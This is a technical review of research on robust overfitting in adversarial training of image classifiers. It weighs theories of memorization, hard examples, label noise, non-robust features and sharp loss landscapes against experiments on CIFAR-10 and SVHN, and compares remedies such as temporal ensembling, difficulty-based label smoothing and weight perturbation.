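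By the time U reaches 0.006, the clean margin is about 6 and the expression has dropped to 0.7. The clean pictures now have little effect because the network already classifies them correctly. The attacked pictures also have little effect, since the attack leaves a tenth of the signal and cubing reduces that to a thousandth. The signal's growth therefore stalls while it contributes only 0.006 to the attacked margin.

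The loss on attacked training pictures is still high, and the network has one other way to reduce it, which is to memorize the noise in each picture. The attacker can't change the noise patches, so the network's response to that noise works just as well under attack. This response, V, grows for each training picture until the network fits the attacked version too.

This memorized noise doesn't help on a new picture. Suppose V is equally likely to be 0.05 or −0.05 there. The clean margin is still about 6, so the network classifies the clean picture correctly. The attacked margin is either 0.056 or −0.044, so under attack the network is right only about half the time. Li and Li prove that as the dimension grows, clean test error and robust training error go to zero while robust test error is at least about one half.

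### How much signal the attack leaves

The outcome depends on the attack removing nearly all the signal. The theorem sets the budget to:

$$\epsilon = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}\,\mathrm{polylog}(d)}\right)$$

Here d is the number of values in a patch, and polylog(d) is a power of log d. When d is 100, this leaves at most about a tenth of the signal.

A perfectly robust rule exists in this setting. The noise is at right angles to the signal, so a classifier that measured only the signal direction would be right after every attack the training setup permits. The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent memorizes noise even though a simple robust rule is available. But it assumes that the robust rule has a very weak effect on the loss and that attacks cannot alter the memorized noise. On real images, an attacker can alter every pixel, including whatever details the network has memorized.

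Li and Li also ran a simulation with 20 training pictures, each with two patches of 100 values. After 100 steps, the network classified all the training pictures correctly, with and without an attack. On test pictures, its accuracy was 98.5% without an attack and 17.5% with one. Its responses to signal and noise went through the three phases.

In the simulation, however, both the signal strength and the budget are 10, so the attacker can erase the signal completely. Positive and negative images then differ only in random noise, and no classifier can score more than 50% under this attack. The 17.5% is therefore not evidence that training memorizes when it could learn robust features, because the simulation has none. It is also below the 50% that the theory predicts for an attack on the signal alone. Li and Li measured it with standard PGD, which probably altered the noise patches as well.

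The theorem also requires λ to be less than 1, which excludes pure PGD-AT. Without a clean loss, the expression above would, in the example, start at about 0.45 instead of 50, and the network might not learn the signal. Because the theorem describes the end of training, it explains a large robust generalization gap but not why robust test accuracy first rises and then falls.

The theorem on benign overfitting in transformers uses very similar artificial pictures but reaches the opposite result. In its setting, the signal that remains after the attack is large relative to the noise, so the network fits its attacked training data and stays robust on new data. Together, the two theorems suggest that the strength of the remaining signal largely determines whether fitting the training set does harm. Nobody has measured that strength for CIFAR-10. The ratio of 0.30 doesn't measure it, because pictures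 can be far apart in pixel values even when the features that a network learns easily are fragile.

### Hard examples and a "memorization feature"

Lee and colleagues trace the problem to hard examples. They begin with a linear classifier and two correctly classified examples, one near the decision boundary and one further away. In logistic training, an example affects the weights roughly in proportion to how far its predicted probability falls short of 1. If the two examples have scores of 1 and 4, these shortfalls are 0.27 and 0.02, a difference of 0.25. An attack that lowers both scores by 1 raises the shortfalls to 0.50 and 0.05, and the difference to 0.45. Lee and colleagues prove that the difference always grows if the attack lowers the scores by less than their average and the inputs are of similar size.

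An attack makes hard examples count for more in training. This result is derived, and measurements of prediction errors on CIFAR-10 agree with it. But it only identifies which examples have more influence, and a network could still learn robust features from them.

To explain memorization, Lee and colleagues add a second model, in which every feature follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The table gives each feature's mean for an example with label +1. The means have the opposite signs for label −1.

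| Feature | Normal example | Hard example in training | New hard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature | η | 0 (always) | 0 (always) |
| Each non-robust feature | βη | βη | βη |
| Memorization feature | 0 (always) | η | βη |

The attacker can shift each feature by ε, which lies between βη and η. For example, if η = 2, βη = 0.5 and ε = 1, the attack lowers the mean of the robust feature from 2 to 1, which still points to the correct class, and lowers the mean of a non-robust feature from 0.5 to −0.5, which points to the wrong one. The memorization feature behaves like the robust feature on a hard example from the training set and like a non-robust feature on a new hard example.

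An adversarially trained linear classifier then ignores the non-robust features. With m normal and n hard training examples, its weights on the robust and memorization features are:

$$w_{\text{robust}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}, \qquad w_{\text{memorization}} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}$$

With nine normal examples for every hard one, the weights are about 0.99 and 0.11. Lee and colleagues derive these weights by assuming that no input vector has length greater than 1, but examples drawn from these distributions would rarely meet that condition.

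As in the experiments on hard pictures, the model's classifier can fit attacked hard examples during training but misclassifies most new ones. This follows almost directly from the definition of the feature as robust in training and fragile afterwards. The model describes memorization but does not explain why a network would learn such a feature.

Lee and colleagues argue that something like this feature must exist. Their argument is that if hard pictures had robust features, a network trained on the other 45,000 pictures should classify some of them correctly under attack, but it classifies none correctly. If hard pictures had only non-robust features, a network trained on them couldn't fit them under attack, but it can. This overlooks robust features that are rare. If only a few training pictures of birds show a certain beak, a network trained without those pictures won't learn to use the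 beak, even if it would survive an attack. Failure on left-out pictures shows what the network learned from the remaining pictures, and Feldman's theory of rare subpopulations would predict much the same failure.

According to their theorems, as the number of hard examples grows, accuracy on new normal examples falls, both with and without an attack. On new hard examples, clean accuracy rises but robust accuracy falls. These results would be important because they would link memorizing hard examples to worse performance on normal ones.

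All of these trends depend on Lee and colleagues' assumption that the classifier adds a nonzero constant b to its score. They leave b out when they derive the weights, and because the two classes are mirror images, nothing in the model makes b nonzero. If b is zero, the sign of the robust feature decides how each normal example is classified. A smaller positive weight doesn't change that sign, so the number of hard examples has no effect on normal ones. In the example above, robust accuracy on normal examples would stay at 84%.

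The effect in the theorem is tiny even with a sizeable constant. If b = 0.5, making a tenth of the training set hard lowers robust accuracy on normal examples from 81.23% to 81.20%. In the corresponding experiment, leaving out the hardest tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images raised PGD-AT's final robust accuracy by 2.7 points. The experiment is much better evidence that hard examples do harm than the theorem is.

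### Hard examples and steep functions

Liu and colleagues derive the harm that hard examples cause without assuming a special feature, starting with logistic regression. They prove that if the training data are separable under attack, the weights of this linear model converge to the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. Only the hardest examples, which lie closest to the boundary and have the highest loss, determine that direction.

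They then assume that the data come in several groups, each with a different distance between the two class centres. The centres all lie along one line, and every group has the same amount of noise. A classifier trained on a group whose centres are close together learns a less accurate direction, so it has a higher robust error on the whole mixture than one trained on a group whose centres are farther apart. The difference grows with the perturbation budget, at least until the budget is so large that both classifiers fail on almost everything.

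This derivation needs no assumption about memorization, but it covers only training on one group at a time, so it doesn't show how hard examples affect training when easier ones are present. It also requires far more input dimensions than training examples. For 10,000 examples, the stated condition requires more than 930,000 dimensions, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

For nonlinear networks, Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, their measure of how abruptly the output can change. When the number of parameters P is large, the bound is approximately:

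$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\gamma}{128}\sqrt{\frac{N D}{c\,P\log(4WJ/\gamma)}}, \qquad \gamma = \sigma^2 + h^2 - C$$

The constant c describes how spread out the data are, W limits the range of the weights, and J limits how fast the output changes as the weights change. C is the mean squared error on the attacked training set. The term h measures how far the attack can move the network's output, and σ² is how uncertain the label remains once the input is known. The bound applies only when γ is positive, meaning the network fits its training data more closely than the uncertainty in the labels justifies.

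The reasoning behind the bound is that if similar inputs have unpredictable labels, a function that fits them all has to change quickly from one to the next. The bound rises as the training error C falls, which is consistent with the idea that a network becomes more fragile late in training. It also rises with σ², which Liu and colleagues treat as the difficulty of the examples.

In their experiments, however, they measure difficulty by average loss. A picture can have a high loss because its label is uncertain or wrong, or because it shows an unusual view of an ordinary object. In the second case, σ² would be close to zero. The theorem requires some uncertainty in the labels of every group, while Li and Li assume classes so well separated that the picture always determines the label. The two theories therefore explain memorization in different kinds of data, and Yang and colleagues' measurements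 suggest that CIFAR-10 is mostly well separated.

A more serious problem is that the bound is very small. Liu and colleagues tested it with a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, trained on 10,000 images. Since γ can't exceed 2, the bound is below 0.03 if c and the logarithm are about 1, and lower still if they are larger. Their numerical estimates for the trained networks, which are upper limits, range from about 29,000 to 5.7 million. A lower bound this small can't explain why the networks are steep.

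The estimates fit the general idea in several ways. They rose throughout training, fastest for networks trained on the hardest pictures, and with per-pixel attacks they also increased with the budget. But with ℓ2 attacks on the hardest pictures, they rose from 606,000 at a budget of 0.5 to 801,000 at 0.75, then fell to 776,000 at 1.0.

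## Does memorizing hard examples cause robust overfitting?

Networks in adversarial training begin to fit the hard training images at about the time their robust test accuracy starts to fall, but the timing alone doesn't show that one causes the other. Researchers have also attributed robust overfitting to overconfident labels, losses that fall too low, features that the attacker adds to the images, and a sharp loss landscape. Two of the best-known explanations appear to attribute it to opposite kinds of training images.

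### Labels that demand too much confidence

A one-hot label gives one class a probability of 1 and every other class 0, so a network can always lower its loss by becoming more confident in the labeled class. PGD-AT uses the same label for the worst perturbation of each picture. Dong and colleagues argue that this target is wrong for pictures near the boundary between two classes. For a cat that looks a little like a dog, 95% confidence might be appropriate when the picture is unaltered, but only 60% after an attack that strengthens the resemblance, and the target is still 100%. They propose that the network memorizes these unsuitable labels late in training and loses robustness as a result. They aren't claiming that CIFAR-10's labels are mistaken, since a label can be right for a picture and still be a poor target for everything within 8/255 of it.

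The first of their two pieces of evidence is that robust overfitting does not occur when the perturbation budget is small. This fits the hypothesis, but it also fits almost any other explanation, because adversarial training with a tiny budget is nearly the same as ordinary training.

The same pictures are also hard for different networks. Dong and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting weights and ranked all the training pictures by their loss under attack. Kendall's rank coefficient was 0.85, which means that the two rankings put about 92% of all pairs of pictures in the same order. Difficulty is therefore mostly a property of the pictures, as the hypothesis requires. But a clear, correctly labelled photograph of an unusual bird would also be hard for every network.

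Changing the labels is a better test. Dong and colleagues added a penalty for departing from a running average of the network's earlier predictions, so that pictures it had classified with low confidence kept a less confident target. This reduced the drop in robust accuracy between the best and last epochs from 7.7 points to 1.0. Label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the correct class of every picture, reduced it only to 4.8 points. Softer targets thus worked better when they reflected the network's confidence on each picture, as one would expect if only some labels were unsuitable. However, the penalty discourages any late change in the predictions, so it could help even if the labels were not the problem.

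### Label noise created by the attack

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, give a more formal version of this idea. They assume that every input has a true distribution over labels, which an attack can shift. In adversarial training, the attacked picture still keeps the clean picture's label. If an attack lowers the true probability of "cat" from 100% to 90% on every cat picture, they count this as equivalent to at least 10% wrong labels.

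Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, p, in the attacked training set:

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M \;-\; \text{sampling error}$$

Here q is the average true probability of the assigned label on clean pictures, L limits how fast that probability can change, and σ_m and σ_M are its smallest and largest curvature near the picture. The first term grows with the budget and the pictures' ambiguity. If the label of every clean picture is certain, q is 1, the first term vanishes and the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore applies only to data that are ambiguous before any attack. CIFAR-10 has some ambiguous pictures, but its classes are well separated in pixel values, and a change of 8/255 rarely alters what a person sees.

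The experiments are more persuasive. Dong, Liu and Shang attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures once, using an adversarially trained network. They then trained a new network on these fixed, altered pictures in the ordinary way, with the original labels. With a large attack budget, such as 16/255, test error fell and then rose markedly. It did not rise with unaltered pictures, or with random noise strong enough to make the test error comparable. The overfitting therefore depends on the alteration being adversarial.

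This doesn't prove that the labels were wrong in the sense of the theorem. Ilyas and colleagues showed that adversarial perturbations carry faint patterns typical of another class. A frozen picture of a cat with dog patterns still looks like a cat to a person, but training on it with the label "cat" teaches the network to associate dog patterns with cats. That could cause the overfitting even if the true label distribution hardly changed.

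Two other results fit the label-noise account. Robust overfitting weakened when Dong, Liu and Shang trained only on the pictures that a group of networks classified most confidently, although this selection also removes hard pictures, whatever makes them hard. They also replaced the labels with softened predictions from an earlier network. The amount of softening that best matched the labels of held-out attacked pictures also best prevented the late decline. This evidence is more specific because they could measure the match without looking at overfitting.

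They also trained for far longer than usual. In a fairly large network, robust test error rose and then began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. This second fall, called epoch-wise double descent, usually appears in ordinary training only when many labels are wrong. Rice and colleagues had treated double descent and robust overfitting as separate, but most of their runs lasted only a few hundred epochs. The similarity supports the label-noise explanation only indirectly, since wrong labels may not be the only cause of this curve.

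### Removing pictures by their loss

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They noticed that most training images have a small loss under weak attacks, where robust overfitting does not occur, while under strong attacks many have a small loss and many have a large one. Either group could be causing the overfitting, so they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, leaving out images in different ranges of loss.

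Robust test accuracy still fell when large-loss images were removed from about epoch 100, just before the decline normally begins. The removal started that late to keep training stable. Removing small-loss images from the very start of training eliminated the decline. The same contrast appeared on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a larger network, and under an ℓ2 budget.

Yu and colleagues then divided the small-loss pictures into those that already had a small loss before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 and those that reached one only afterwards. The decline came mainly from the second group. They argue that as the network becomes more robust, the attacks on some pictures become too weak to be useful, and training on them eventually does harm. They don't explain why training on weak attacks would reduce robustness rather than have no effect.

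The training method that Yu and colleagues built on these results counts a CIFAR-10 image as "small loss" if its loss is below 1.5. At a loss of 1.5, the network gives the correct class a probability of only 22%, so it may still misclassify some small-loss images.

Their general algorithm compares each picture's current loss with the threshold every time the picture comes up in a batch, and they describe the removal experiment as the special case in which pictures below the threshold contribute nothing to the update. This implies that a picture is left out only while its loss is below the threshold, which amounts to early stopping for each picture separately. The experiment is therefore good evidence that robust overfitting requires very low losses, but it doesn't show that easy pictures cause it.

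A further experiment supports this reading. Yu and colleagues raised the loss on small-loss pictures instead of removing them, and the late decline in robustness shrank as they set the threshold higher. When they lowered the loss on those pictures even further, robustness got worse.

The evidence about large-loss pictures is weaker. The two removals began about 100 epochs apart, so they aren't directly comparable. Dong and colleagues also got a conflicting result when they adapted co-teaching, a method for noisy labels in which two networks choose training pictures for each other. In the original method, each network chooses the pictures with the smallest loss, on the theory that a large loss suggests a wrong label. With this filter, robust accuracy fell by only 0.75 points late in training, compared with 7.7 without it, though its peak was also 1.4 points lower. Filtering out large-loss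 pictures throughout training may prevent a decline that removing them at epoch 100 does not.

### Do the two explanations conflict?

The large-loss and small-loss explanations refer to losses at different times, although Hameed and Buesser (2022) describe them as conflicting in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*. Suppose an image's loss under attack falls from 2.5 at epoch 95 to 0.3 at epoch 160, as the probability the network gives the correct class rises from 8% to 74%. Dong and colleagues would call this image a memorized hard example, while Yu and colleagues would say it became a small-loss example after the learning rate dropped.

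| Loss before the drop | Loss late in training | For Dong and colleagues | For Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Easy example | Small-loss from the start, little harm |
| Large | Small | Memorized hard example, harmful | Became small-loss later, harmful |
| Large | Large | Hard example, not yet memorized | Large-loss, little harm |

Hameed and Buesser's comparison suggests that the remedies overlap. In standard adversarial training, the share of images with a loss below 0.5 grew to over 40% after the learning rate dropped. Yu and colleagues' remedy, which perturbs the weights to raise small losses, held this share to about 20%. Dong and colleagues' penalty, though designed for hard examples, gave a figure in between. Using both remedies left final robust accuracy at 57.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 57.5% for the weight perturbation alone, a difference within the variation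 between runs. If the two remedies dealt with separate causes, combining them would likely give a larger gain, unless one cause accounted for nearly all of the decline.

Yu and colleagues removed large-loss pictures at epoch 100, but this did not prevent the decline, as it should have if the very hardest pictures were the whole cause. The two explanations are compatible only if moderately hard pictures are also harmful. The loss on these pictures would have been too small for Yu and colleagues to remove them, but would still have fallen a long way afterwards.

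To settle this, researchers could train several reference networks and record each picture's loss under attack just before the learning rate drops and again at the end of training. They would use these losses to sort the pictures into the three rows of the table, with finer divisions for moderate losses. They would then train a new network on all the pictures until the learning rate drops, make several copies, and continue training each copy with a different group left out. The groups should be equal in size and have the same mix of classes, and one copy should be trained without a random group for comparison.

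If memorizing hard examples causes the decline, the decline should shrink most in the copy without the pictures whose loss goes from large to small. If a low loss does harm regardless of a picture's history, removing the pictures that were easy all along should help about as much. The groups must stay fixed throughout, because choosing new pictures in every batch would again only impose a minimum loss. Another copy could keep the large-to-small pictures but soften their labels, to test whether the labels or the pictures themselves do the harm. Yu and colleagues' division of the small-loss pictures comes closest to this design, but it has no random group and doesn't separate hard pictures from moderately difficult ones.

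### Learning the attacker's features

Neither explanation shows exactly how fitting a training picture makes new pictures easier to attack. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes a mechanism based on non-robust features, the brittle patterns an attacker can alter. The paper treats adversarial training as a game between an attacker and a trainer. At a high learning rate the two are evenly matched, and the network cannot fit all the patterns the attacker adds. A lower learning rate lets the network draw finer boundaries around individual pictures and begin to memorize those patterns.

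Suppose an attack adds faint dog patterns to a training picture of a cat, and the network classifies it as a dog. After the learning rate drops, the network learns to classify this picture as a cat, so it starts to associate those dog patterns with cats. Previously, an attacker had to add patterns from another class to get a new picture of a dog misclassified. Now adding more dog patterns may make the network classify it as a cat.

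Wang and colleagues found no robust overfitting when they kept the learning rate at 0.1. Whenever they lowered it, early or late, robust overfitting followed at once, and larger cuts made it worse. This is good evidence that the learning rate matters, but a sudden drop can't be necessary, because Dong, Liu and Shang saw robust overfitting at a fixed learning rate and Rice and colleagues saw it under smooth schedules. Wang and colleagues reply that smooth schedules only delay the point at which the trainer becomes too strong.

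They also tested the mechanism, starting with whether attacks made during adversarial training really contain patterns of the wrong class. They attacked training pictures at epoch 60 and labeled each successful attack with the class the network had wrongly predicted. After further training on these pictures, without new attacks, the same network had over 55% accuracy on clean test pictures, compared with about 10% when the labels were random. But the comparison is uneven, because the network already predicted the new labels and had little to unlearn, whereas random labels forced it to change almost all its predictions. A fresh network, like the one Ilyas and colleagues used, would have made a better test.

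Another test ran attacks that had succeeded at epoch 60 on later versions of the network. Without a drop in the learning rate, the later versions classified fewer than 25% of these attacked pictures correctly. With the drop, they classified most of them correctly, but the improvement did not carry over to test pictures. The network's fit to the old attacks was therefore specific to its training pictures, as any memorization account would predict.

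Wang and colleagues also added non-robust features to the training images before continuing adversarial training for ten epochs. Stronger features led to lower robust test accuracy, especially after the learning rate dropped. But they created these features by lowering the network's loss, so the features pointed to the correct class. According to the theory, robust overfitting comes from features that point to the wrong class, which this experiment didn't add.

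A fourth check used attacks on test pictures. If the network had learned false associations, attacks that made it answer "cat" should need fewer real cat patterns. Wang and colleagues tested such attacks on the network saved at epoch 60. The more the attacked network had overfit, the less often the epoch 60 network gave the same wrong answer. That fits the theory, but attacks usually transfer less well between networks as their weights move apart, so ordinary weight changes during training could explain at least part of the result.

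The most distinctive prediction is that if attacks on training cats often produce the answer "dog" before the learning rate drops, attacks on test dogs should produce "cat" more often afterwards. Wang and colleagues found this correlation, and it was nearly absent when the learning rate didn't drop. The errors between pairs of classes also became more symmetric. But a simpler explanation might account for both results. When a network learns to call a dog-like cat "cat", the boundary moves towards the dogs, and some of them end up on the wrong side. Learning Xu and colleagues' example of a plate that looks like an apple would have the same effect, whether or not the shared features were robust.

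The effect of attack strength helps distinguish this account from label noise. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, robust overfitting grew with the attack budget up to about 10/255 and then weakened, much as Wei and colleagues found. Raising the training budget only after the learning rate dropped also reduced overfitting. A larger budget should distort the true labels more, so if the amount of label noise alone determined overfitting, a larger budget should have made it worse. Noisy labels could still be the cause if they do harm only when the network fits them, since a stronger attack makes fitting harder. In that case, the amount of noise matters less than the trainer's ability to fit the attacker's examples.

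Wang and colleagues object that explanations based on memorized labels can't account for why ordinary training hardly overfits, but this doesn't apply to the one-hot hypothesis, which concerns a mismatch that an attack creates. Dong, Liu and Shang found overfitting even when they trained on frozen images, with no attacker responding to the network. This result challenges the idea of a game more than it challenges the proposed mechanism, since a network trained on frozen images can learn the same false associations.

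### Sharp loss landscapes

Another explanation looks at the weights instead of the pictures. During robust overfitting the loss landscape becomes sharper, so a small change in the weights raises the loss more. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, model the network at each stage of training as a cloud of possible weights, scattered by the randomness of the batches. Their bound on the cloud's average loss on new attacked pictures includes this term:

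$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)$$

H is the curvature of the adversarial loss, and Σ describes how widely the weights are scattered. In a single direction, the term is half the curvature times the variance. With a curvature of 10 and a variance of 0.02, it is 0.1. If a drop in the learning rate cuts the variance to 0.002, the term falls to 0.01, which would match the jump in robust accuracy just after the drop. If the curvature then rises to 100, the term returns to 0.1, which would match the decline. Xu and Zhang report that the curvature keeps rising as training continues.

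This account fits the timing well, but it doesn't explain why the curvature rises. Memorization could be the cause, since changing the weights may easily disrupt a boundary that bends closely around individual pictures. Sharpness would then be another description of the same process rather than a competing cause. Sharpness is also an unreliable guide to the robust generalization gap, as Kim, Park and colleagues found.

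### Changing the labels of hard pictures

In more recent experiments, Lee and colleagues kept every picture in the training set but softened the labels of some, giving the correct class a probability of 0.9. Softening the labels of the hardest pictures raised robust test accuracy about as much as removing those pictures did, while softening the labels of the easiest pictures lowered it. With PGD-AT, softening labels more for harder pictures raised robust accuracy by about two points, while spreading the same total amount of softening evenly over all the pictures made almost no difference. These results support the one-hot hypothesis more strongly than the evidence from small budgets or from the agreement between networks, because only the labels changed.

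The random-label experiment is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Robust test accuracy followed much the same course whether the 5,000 hardest images had random or correct labels. If slightly unsuitable labels caused the decline, completely random ones should have made it much worse. Either the correct labels of these images were already about as harmful as random ones, or fitting the images does the harm whatever the label. The softer labels could have helped in either case, because they also weaken the pressure to fit those images closely.

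When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest tenth of the images shortly before the learning rate dropped, PGD-AT's robust accuracy rose by only 0.8 points under a strong attack and fell slightly under plain PGD. These figures don't directly measure the late decline in robust accuracy, but that decline persisted when Yu and colleagues removed large-loss images, so the very hardest images are probably not the whole cause. Much of the rest most likely comes from images of moderate difficulty that the network fits only after the learning rate drops.

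## Does preventing memorization make a network robust?

If a network loses robustness because it fits moderately hard pictures late in training, a method that stops it from fitting them should prevent the loss. If memorization is also the main reason attacks on new pictures succeed, the same method should make the network far more robust than early stopping does. Researchers designed most of these methods to improve scores, but the results also support the first idea much more than the second.

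### Temporal ensembling

The penalty with which Dong and colleagues tested their hypothesis about one-hot labels comes from temporal ensembling, a technique for training with few or unreliable labels. For each training picture xᵢ, the training program stores a running average pᵢ of the probabilities that the network has given to the classes, and updates it once per epoch:

$$p_i \leftarrow \eta\, p_i + (1-\eta)\, f_\theta(x_i)$$

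With η = 0.9, the old average counts for nine tenths and the latest prediction on the unaltered picture for one tenth. The program rescales the average so that its entries add up to 1, which gives p̂ᵢ, and then minimizes:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i'\in\mathcal{S}(x_i)} \Big\{ L(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i) + w\,\|f_\theta(x_i')-\hat p_i\|_2^2 \Big\}$$

The first term is the usual PGD-AT loss. The second grows as the prediction under attack moves away from the running average. Dong and colleagues raised the weight w gradually to 30, so the network learns mostly from the labels at first and mostly from the penalty later.

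Suppose the running average for a picture of a cat is 0.6 "cat" and 0.4 "dog". Without the penalty, the loss keeps falling as the probability of "cat" under attack approaches 1. With w = 1, the loss plus the penalty is lowest when that probability is about 0.88, and with w = 30, when it is about 0.61. For an easy picture with an average of 0.99 "cat", the penalty hardly changes the best probability.

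The method slows memorization but doesn't rule it out, because the average gradually moves toward the network's current predictions. If the prediction on the unaltered cat image rises to 0.9 and stays there, the average reaches 0.63 after one epoch and about 0.80 after ten.

The average comes from predictions on unaltered pictures, but the penalty applies to predictions on attacked ones, so it also pushes the two together, much as TRADES does. Some of the benefit could come from that. When Dong and colleagues added the penalty to TRADES, the best accuracy against AutoAttack rose only from 24.61% to 25.27% on CIFAR-100, but from 40.36% to 51.45% on SVHN. TRADES alone had lost only 1.5 points late in training on SVHN, so preventing that loss can't explain the whole 11-point gain, and the penalty must do something else as well.

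### What the remedy recovers

The table shows Dong and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured against AutoAttack. They chose the best epoch by accuracy on attacked test images, which slightly inflates the "best" figures. Self-adaptive training mixes each label with a running average of past predictions.

| Method added to PGD-AT | Clean, best epoch | Robust, best epoch | Robust, last epoch | Late fall in points |
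|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.75% | 47.74% | 41.84% | 5.90 |
| Uniform label smoothing | 82.68% | 49.02% | 44.39% | 4.63 |
| Co-teaching | 81.94% | 49.60% | 48.49% | 1.11 |
| Self-adaptive training | 82.81% | 50.21% | 49.73% | 0.48 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 84.84% | 50.42% | 49.83% | 0.59 |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.35% | 50.59% | 49.62% | 0.97 |

Adding temporal ensembling to PGD-AT makes the final network 7.8 points more robust. Early stopping alone would have recovered 5.9 of those points, so the final network with temporal ensembling is about 1.9 points more robust than the best network from PGD-AT alone. If both runs stop at their best epochs, the gain is 2.9 points.

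At its best epoch, the PGD-AT network correctly labels 83.75% of test pictures when they are unaltered and 47.74% under AutoAttack. It therefore gets about 36 of every 100 test pictures wrong only when they are attacked. This gap exists before the late fall in robust accuracy begins and is six times as large as that fall. Temporal ensembling narrows the gap to about 32 points, partly by lowering clean accuracy.

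Memorization may still contribute to those 36 points. They are the difference in accuracy between clean and attacked test pictures. Robust memorization appears as a difference between attacked training pictures and attacked test pictures, so a network could have the same 36-point gap with a great deal of memorization or with none.

Memorization may also start many epochs before the best epoch. Robust test accuracy peaks when the harm from further training begins to outweigh the benefit, and until then a network could be memorizing pictures while the useful features it learns more than make up for the harm. Temporal ensembling raised peak accuracy by 2.9 points, which is consistent with memorization already doing some harm by then, though softer targets could have helped in other ways. A better test would leave random pictures out of training and, at the best epoch, compare robust accuracy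 on them with robust accuracy on similar pictures the network trained on.

Co-teaching has a lower peak accuracy than PGD-AT under plain PGD, which Dong and colleagues attributed to the training images it discards. Under AutoAttack, however, its peak is 1.9 points higher, so discarding images with a large loss may harm robustness less than they thought.

### Softer labels and averaged weights

Distillation trains a network on another network's predicted probabilities, which are usually less extreme than one-hot labels. The version in the table uses one adversarially trained teacher and one ordinary teacher. It also averages the network's weights over the course of training:

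$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Here θ′ is the averaged network and τ determines how slowly it changes. The averaging probably isn't what prevents memorization. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), averaged weights still lost robustness after the learning rate changed, and averaging also helped in a run where robust overfitting had disappeared. Dong, Liu and Shang found that distillation from a robust teacher, with tuned settings, could prevent the late decline without averaging. They also found that the benefit of averaging depended heavily on when it started and how fast the average changed.

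Lee and colleagues soften the labels directly, in proportion to difficulty. After 90 epochs, they rescale their counts of how often the network misclassified each unaltered picture, so that the easiest has a difficulty s of 0 and the hardest a difficulty of 1. They then continue training with this probability for the correct class:

$$1-(1-\lambda)\,s$$

The other classes share the rest equally. If λ is 0.7, for example, the easiest picture keeps its one-hot label, the hardest gets 0.7, and a picture halfway between them gets 0.85.

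Lee and colleagues justify the rule by extending their model of robust and memorization features. In the extended model, the best probability for the correct class is proportional to the strength of a picture's robust feature. A picture with no robust feature would then give its correct class a probability of zero, but the minimum they allow on CIFAR-10 is one in ten. So the theorem supports softening the labels of hard pictures more than those of easy ones, but it doesn't support this particular formula.

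They compared their method with three of the others on a larger network, using adaptive auto attack. PGD-AT alone scored 51.8%, temporal ensembling 52.84%, self-adaptive training 52.94%, distillation with weight averaging 53.49%, and difficulty-based smoothing 53.98%. The four remedies differ by little more than a point, so these scores give little reason to prefer one explanation of memorization over another. Adding weight averaging to difficulty-based smoothing raised its score to 55.91%, which again suggests that averaging and softer labels help in different ways.

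Difficulty-based smoothing raised PGD-AT's robust accuracy by 2.2 points at a perturbation budget of 8/255, 2.1 at 4/255 and 1.5 at 2/255. Robust overfitting is slight at 2/255, so much of the gain there must come from something other than preventing the drop in robust accuracy late in training. Hard images may already do some harm before robust accuracy peaks, or softer labels may be better targets.

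On SVHN, difficulty-based smoothing raised robust accuracy from 52.88% to 76.53% under plain PGD, but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under adaptive auto attack. Most of the apparent gain was therefore resistance to PGD specifically. Softer labels may change the network's outputs in a way that makes PGD's gradients less useful, without making the network as robust as its accuracy under PGD suggests.

### A network without the late fall can still be fragile

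Yu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to pictures whose loss has fallen too low, so they designed two ways to keep that loss up.

One version multiplies every loss below 1.5 by whatever factor brings it up to 1.5. For a picture with a loss of 0.1, the factor is 15, so it moves the weights 15 times as far as it otherwise would. Yu and colleagues suggest that such large steps keep the network from fitting the training pictures closely.

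At each step, the other version finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss on the low-loss pictures, applies it, and calculates the training update at the changed weights. A fit that depends on finely adjusted weights presumably stops working after this change, so training has to find a fit that still works.

These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | PGD, best epoch | PGD, last epoch | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
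|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 52.29% | 44.43% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| Loss scaling | 56.90% | 56.87% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| Weight perturbation | 58.48% | 57.65% | 50.70% | 50.32% |

Measured with PGD, loss scaling raises robust accuracy and limits its late fall to 0.03 points. Measured with AutoAttack, however, its robust accuracy at the best epoch is about 20 points lower than PGD-AT's. Yu and colleagues explain that scaling the loss makes a network vulnerable to attacks that rescale its output scores before computing the gradient. They say this doesn't matter because they built this version only to verify the cause of robust overfitting. But the vulnerability also makes it a poor test of that cause, because a network that was never very robust has less robustness to lose.

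Weight perturbation provides much better evidence. It nearly removes the late fall in robust accuracy under both attacks and raises the best AutoAttack result by 2.7 points, about as much as temporal ensembling does. When Yu and colleagues raised the threshold above 1.5, robust accuracy fell and training eventually collapsed, because the network couldn't fit its training images closely enough to learn from them.

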